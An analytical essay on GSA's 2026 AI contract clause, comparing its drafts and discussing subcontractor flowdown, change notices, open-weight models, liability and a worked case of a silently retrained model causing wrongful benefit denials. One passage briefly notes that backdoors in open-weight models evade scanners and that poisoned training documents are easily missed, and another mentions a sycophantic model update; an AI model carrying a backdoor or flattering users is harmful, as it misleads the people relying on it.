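A vendor that uses another company's model can tell GSA when the model last changed only if the developer tells the vendor. Agencies try to get this information through flowdown clauses, which require the main contractor to impose the same duties on its subcontractors.

Suppose a benefits agency wants nobody to train a model on applicants' records. It puts a ban in its contract with the prime contractor and requires the prime to include the same ban in its subcontracts. If the subcontractor that scans the forms breaks the ban, the agency usually cannot sue it, because the two have no contract with each other. The agency has to hold the prime responsible, and the prime has to pursue the subcontractor.

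This works well when the prime contractor can set the terms, as it probably can with a small scanning company. But a large model developer can refuse to change its standard terms for one contractor. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* points out that AI providers may have no contract with the government and may not know they are supporting federal work. If the developer refuses, the prime has to find another model, turn down the government contract, or promise the government something it cannot make the developer do.

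GSA spent most of 2026 trying to write a flowdown clause for language models that contractors could live with. The result is clause 552.239-7001.

### Three versions of GSA's clause

GSA circulated a first draft of its AI acquisition policy in January 2026 and another in March that drew strong objections from industry (Holland & Knight, 2026). It published a formal proposal on 17 June, received more than 75 comments, and announced the final version on 28 September. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) explains that the policy is a class deviation, which takes effect before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use the policy immediately, and it became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October.

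The table compares the March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), with the two later versions. The June column mostly follows Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), but the incident deadline comes from PubKGroup and the testing right from Alston & Bird. "Probably the same" marks terms that match in the March and final versions. The final column combines Will's report with Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) and Zava's *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (2026). Decommissioning means shutting a system down and removing it.

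| Subject | March draft | June proposal | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | The prime, which answers for any company that provides, operates or licenses the AI | The prime and four kinds of supplier, each with its own clause | The prime, and subcontractors that do AI work and handle government data |
| Foreign models | A ban, which extends to foreign components | A duty to "maximize" the use of models from US companies free of foreign control | Foreign-control requirements, which the prime need not pass down for fully open models and open components |
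| Government data | No use for training other models; staff may read it only when strictly necessary | No use for training; more protection for the contractor's own material | Also covers records that reveal how the government works; hosts and support firms get only the access they need |
| Notice of changes | Within 7 days of identifying a harmful change; 30 days before some planned changes | Probably the same 7 days | Within 7 days of identifying a harmful change |
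| Incident reports | Within 72 hours of discovering a confirmed or suspected incident, then daily updates | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause |
| Trial access to a successor model | Reasonable efforts to give 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one | Probably the same | The same, with a weaker duty when another company retires the model |
| Portability and deletion | Export in open formats; certified deletion at the end | Not covered in Crowell & Moring's summary | Documented deletion, including fine-tuned weights; Zava and Will describe no export duty |
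| Testing | The government can run its own tests; the contractor must provide the tools | The government can run its own tests without disclosing them | The government can run its own tests; the contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools |
| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Liability | Decommissioning costs, with no limit, after a termination for breaking the truthfulness and neutrality principles | The same costs with a cap, and only if the contractor fails to fix the problem after written notice | Decommissioning costs after a termination for cause, up to 25 per cent of the affected order |

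Between March and September, GSA replaced several firm duties with duties to try. In March, the prime contractor was responsible for its AI suppliers' compliance. The final clause keeps the prime responsible for carrying out the clause but asks for "best efforts" in choosing and overseeing subcontractors. A contractor that tries hard and fails may not have breached the best-efforts duty. Wiley lists flowdown terms, signed statements from subcontractors and records of the contractor's checks as evidence of compliance, but a contractor could have all of these even if the model gives bad advice.

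GSA also gave up some power over how suppliers limit the use of their models. The March draft included a licence to use the AI for "any lawful Government purpose", similar to what the Pentagon had demanded from Anthropic. In June, GSA narrowed the licence to the work described in the contract.

The final clause is stronger in other ways. It covers assistants, chatbots, agents and document tools if a language model is a material feature and handles government data. The June proposal had exempted models embedded in common commercial products such as word processors. An agency that buys a word processor for its AI writing feature may therefore get protections that M-25-22, OMB's memorandum on buying AI, does not require. The clause does not cover contractors' internal use of AI unless the contracting officer decides otherwise or the government gets access to the tool. If the claims assistant's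 scanning tool reads handwriting with a language model, the prime contractor has to pass the clause down to the scanning company. It probably would not have to if the tool used an older kind of text recognition.

The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, including terms that users accept by clicking a button. This settles disputes between the agency and the prime contractor, but it does not change the contractor's agreement with a developer, because a contract generally does not bind a company that has not signed it.

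### Which change notices survived

The March draft gave the agency a 30-day trial in which it could use the old model and its successor side by side before the old one became unavailable. It also required contractors to give 30 days' notice before adding or materially changing an AI supplier, and before a planned material change to their disclosures about the AI they used.

The terms still include a trial period, for which a contractor must use reasonable efforts to provide 30 days of side-by-side access for a major version and 15 for a minor one. Zava, a blogger on technology management, warns that "reasonable efforts" does not guarantee access. If the contractor does provide it, even 15 days should be enough for the benefits agency to compare the two versions on its 1,060 test claims.

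Neither Zava nor Will describes any requirement for 30 days' advance notice in the final clause. The requirement for notice about new suppliers cannot be in the final clause as worded in March, because it relied on the term "Service Provider", which GSA dropped. FedRAMP still requires notice before a provider sends federal data to a different AI company, but as a condition of certification, not a term of the agency's contract.

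The seven-day notice requirement also remains. It covers a material change that makes output more biased, weakens safety guardrails or limits on the model's behaviour, or makes answers less accurate or truthful. The contractor must describe the change, its purpose, how it evaluated the change and what harm it found. The requirement covers unannounced changes, but the seven days begin when the contractor identifies the change. OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 lasted about four days, so a notice sent on time could have arrived after the fault was gone. Anthropic's routing fault that summer ran for weeks before the company understood it, and the seven days would not have started until then.

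A contractor that uses another company's model must also tell the agency within five business days of learning that the company has decided to retire it, and make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it is available. In a recent example from Zava, Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on 30 November, 61 days later. A contractor that used all five business days would have told its agency on 7 October, leaving 54 days. OpenAI scheduled its testing service, Evals, to shut down on the same November day, so a customer that used Evals to compare models would have had to rebuild its tests in the same weeks.

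In March, the 72-hour notice covered security incidents, as federal information security law defines them. The final version, as Wiley describes it, covers material violations of the clause itself, such as training a model on claims data. If a model starts to leave out medical conditions, that may be neither a security incident nor a violation, so the agency would have to rely on the seven-day notice.

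### Why open-weight models get no exemption

GSA's final clause defines three kinds of open AI. The developer of a fully open model publishes its code, datasets and weights, while the developer of an open-weight model, such as Alibaba's Qwen, publishes only the weights. An open component is a part of a language model system, such as a library that splits text into tokens, whose source code anyone may use, study, change and pass on.

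A prime contractor must pass the terms on a model's origin, ownership, legal jurisdiction and foreign control to its subcontractors for open-weight models, but it does not have to for fully open models or open components.

GSA does not appear to have explained this publicly, but a question in its June proposal suggests a reason. According to Crowell & Moring, GSA asked whether the clause adequately addressed foreign control when changes to a model "could covertly affect Government Data, outputs, or decisions". If the training data and code are public, outsiders can search them for planted material or repeat part of the training. With an open-weight model, they have only the trained weights, and scanners are bad at detecting backdoors designed to evade them.

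This distinction is reasonable, but public data offers limited reassurance because reviewers can easily miss a few poisoned documents among trillions of tokens. The distinction also leaves out an advantage of open-weight models, whose developers cannot secretly change a copy that a contractor has already downloaded. The exception is narrow because, as Wiley describes it, the prime contractor can leave the foreign-control terms out of a subcontract but keeps its own duties.

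The missing exemption may also affect fewer developers than it seems. The clause defines a subcontractor as a company that supplies something in connection with the contract and processes, transmits or handles government data. Alibaba does neither when an American contractor downloads Qwen from a public site. But if the contractor pays a hosting company to run Qwen on disability claims, the host handles the data and must accept the foreign-control terms. An American host could truthfully describe its ownership without knowing anything about how Alibaba trained the model.

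Nvidia referred GSA to a July letter in which more than 230 companies defended open-weight models. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, lists Palantir, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI among the signers. The signers argued that open weights let users run models on their own machines and avoid dependence on one provider. They also warned that relying only on closed models "is not inherently safe", because attackers can breach them and they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

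The letter's point about dependence is strong, but its description of open-weight models as ones anyone can inspect is less convincing, because GSA's distinction depends on the training data, which outsiders cannot see. White House officials took a different approach in August, saying the government would review only closed models for security risks, at least for now. A Chinese open-weight model could escape that review and still create problems for a contractor under GSA's clause.

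### Who should answer for the model

Palantir, which runs platforms that use other companies' models, asked GSA to withdraw the June proposal. The company said it was "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for every aspect of how a third party's AI works. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) make a similar case on behalf of companies that sell commercial products to the government. Most contractors use or integrate a model they don't own, and the coalition said these contractors cannot guarantee that the model is neutral, stop its provider's staff from reviewing content, or force the provider to disclose intermediate steps.

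The contractor behind the claims assistant chose the model, wrote its standing instructions and decides which version to request. It can also test the model directly, which the agency cannot. Palantir is right that a platform provider cannot repair a fault in another company's weights, but if the contractor bears none of the risk, most of it falls on the agency, which has even less control.

A contractor that had to pay for every fault would in effect be insuring the developer's work without being able to inspect it. A large company might accept this for a higher price, but a small one could go bankrupt after one bad update.

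Nvidia's chief external affairs officer, Bruce Andrews, proposed another principle: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." He argued that the June proposal would shut open models out of federal contracts by putting duties on publishers who might never receive government data and could not meet those duties. PSC (2026), a trade group for government contractors, called flowdown to open-weight developers unworkable. In *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026), ACT asked GSA to exempt developers of open models who host no service. GSA largely accepted this argument when it limited flowdown to subcontractors that handle government data.

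Civil-society groups and legal scholars focused on protecting data and making rules clear enough to apply. Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, proposed a test for information that deserves protection. The test is whether the information exists because the government used the AI, whether it reveals how the government works, and whether someone could infer this from many records together even if no single record shows it. The final clause contains nearly the same test, so it would protect a pattern in the benefits agency's requests as well as the medical files.

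Tillipman also welcomed the removal of most references to "unbiased AI principles", which she considered technically and contractually unworkable, Will reported. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wanted requirements that contractors and the educated public can understand. She objected to GSA's plan to test for "unsolicited ideological content" because people could read the phrase in very different ways. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final clause protected government data better than the drafts but left officials some room to pressure vendors for political reasons.

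### Wrongful denials after a silent change

These positions lead to different results when the claims assistant goes wrong. Suppose the developer retrains its model without changing the name, and the share of correct suggestions falls from 95 to 92 per cent. All the additional mistakes are suggestions to refuse valid claims, and officers catch half of them. If the agency handles 400 claims a day, the assistant makes 12 more wrong suggestions each day and the agency wrongly refuses six more people.

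The contractor runs the agency's 1,060 test claims every 20 working days, and the change comes just after a test. If the next test reveals the fall and the contractor takes its full seven calendar days to report it, the agency learns of it 25 working days after the change, when there have already been 150 wrongful denials.

The table shows each party's position under the final clause if the contract includes it and a cloud company runs the model, so that the developer never handles a claim. The entries are inferences from the published descriptions of the clause.

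| Party | What it knew | Whom it had to tell | What it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | That it had retrained the model, but not that claims depended on it | Nobody under the clause | Nothing under the clause |
| Cloud company | That it had loaded new weights | The contractor, within seven days of identifying harm, if the subcontract repeats that duty | Whatever its contract with the contractor provides |
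| Contractor | Nothing until its test | The agency, within seven days of identifying harm | Some decommissioning costs, if the agency terminates the contract for cause |
| Agency | Nothing until the notice, unless officers or applicants complained | The people it wrongly refused | Staff time to find and correct the denials |

The developer made the change but has no duty under the clause. Nvidia's principle works well for a leak, because only the companies that hold the claims can lose them, but it works badly for a silent change, because a developer can make the answers worse without handling any data. Under the March version, the prime contractor would have been responsible for the developer, and under the June proposal the developer would have had its own clause. The final version is more practical for publishers of open models, but it also exempts developers of closed models that run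 on another company's cloud.

If the developer ran the model itself, it would handle the claims and could count as a subcontractor. But it might argue that a standard service sold to thousands of customers is not supplied "in connection with the contract". The prime contractor can avoid that argument only by getting the developer to agree to the terms in writing.

The agency's largest immediate expense would be finding the 150 people. Officers decided 10,000 claims in those 25 days. If they refused 4,000, somebody has to reread all 4,000 files, which costs $120,000 at 30 minutes a file and $60 an hour. Meanwhile, applicants go without payments, and some may never appeal.

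The 25 per cent cap applies only to what the contractor owes for shutting the system down after a termination for cause. On a $1 million order, that is at most $250,000, and the contractor owes nothing for shutdown if the agency keeps the assistant after a repair. To recover the cost of rereading files, the agency would have to rely instead on the contract's ordinary terms on defective work. A contractor could reply that the suggestions were only advice and that officers made the decisions.

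A fair division would depend on what each company could have prevented. The contractor could not have stopped the retraining, but it could have run an automatic check every hour for a few dollars a year. Suppose the check raised an alarm on the first day and a run of the test claims confirmed the problem on the second. With the same seven-day notice, the agency would have known after seven working days and 42 wrongful denials, and would have had to reread about 1,120 refusals at a cost of $33,600. The contractor's slow testing accounts for the other 108 denials and about $86,000 of the cost. Palantir's argument does not apply to that part, because the contractor controlled how often it tested.

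Responsibility for the remaining 42 denials is harder to assign. The contractor could have prevented all of them by using a pinned version, if the developer offered one. Telling the agency at the end of the second day would have prevented 30 of them. Otherwise, the developer was in the best position to prevent them, and only a term in its contract with the cloud company or the prime contractor could make the developer pay.

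McSherry's concern about clear wording applies here too. A contractor might say that a fall of three percentage points is not "material", or that it had not "identified" the change until its engineers finished an investigation. For example, the agency's order could define a material change as a fall of two percentage points on its test claims or a doubling of omitted conditions, and start the seven days at the first alarm from the hourly check. The order could also require the contractor to keep the old version available until the agency accepts the new one.

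The clause should at least make the cause easier to find. It requires contractors to provide summaries of an AI agent's intermediate steps, including which model handled a request and which documents it retrieved, as far as the system performs and records these steps. The summaries might reveal that the software had started sending short files to a smaller model. They would not show that a model had been retrained if its name stayed the same.

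Ending the contract could erase the logs that show which applicants received faulty suggestions. At closeout, the contractor must permanently delete government data and anything it developed for the agency, including backups and fine-tuned weights, unless the agency directs otherwise in writing. Before sending a termination notice, the agency should therefore order the contractor in writing to preserve the logs.

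### Use since October and a government-wide rule

By early December 2026, the clause had been mandatory for new GSA contracts for less than seven weeks. There appear to be no public reports of an agency enforcing it, receiving a seven-day notice or suspending a model under it. GSA planned to add the clause to its main purchasing schedule through an update called Refresh 34, due on 6 November according to Wiley. Because many agencies order from that schedule, this would extend the clause well beyond newly negotiated contracts.

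Contracts from before October do not get the clause automatically. GSA (2026) lets contracting officers decide whether to apply changes in its rules to contracts they have already awarded. If the claims contract dates from 2025, the officer would have to negotiate the new terms with the contractor, which might ask for something in return.

Alston & Bird noted that GSA designed the June proposal for contracts that the whole government can use, including its schedule and OASIS+, a group of contracts for professional services. An agency that writes its own contract does not have to use the clause. Companies have warned that they may seek federal business outside GSA, according to Will's August report. If many did, agencies could get weaker protection when buying from the same suppliers, and GSA would lose some of the buying power it needs to get developers to accept its terms.

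A rule in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs purchasing for most of the executive branch, would close that route. The FAR Council, a group of senior procurement officials, oversees the regulation. Palantir argued that GSA cannot issue a government-wide rule on its own authority. GSA says it will follow the deviation with formal rulemaking and another round of public comment, but it has set no dates, and that process would cover only GSA's own regulation.

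Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026) describes an October appeal for standards on AI in procurement. It concerns agencies' use of AI to evaluate bids, not faulty models inside the products they buy. The council has been rewriting other parts of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, but there appears to be no public proposal for government-wide duties on AI suppliers. Until there is one, an agency with its own contract can copy GSA's wording, as Zava advises private companies to do, and add the thresholds and testing schedule that GSA left out.
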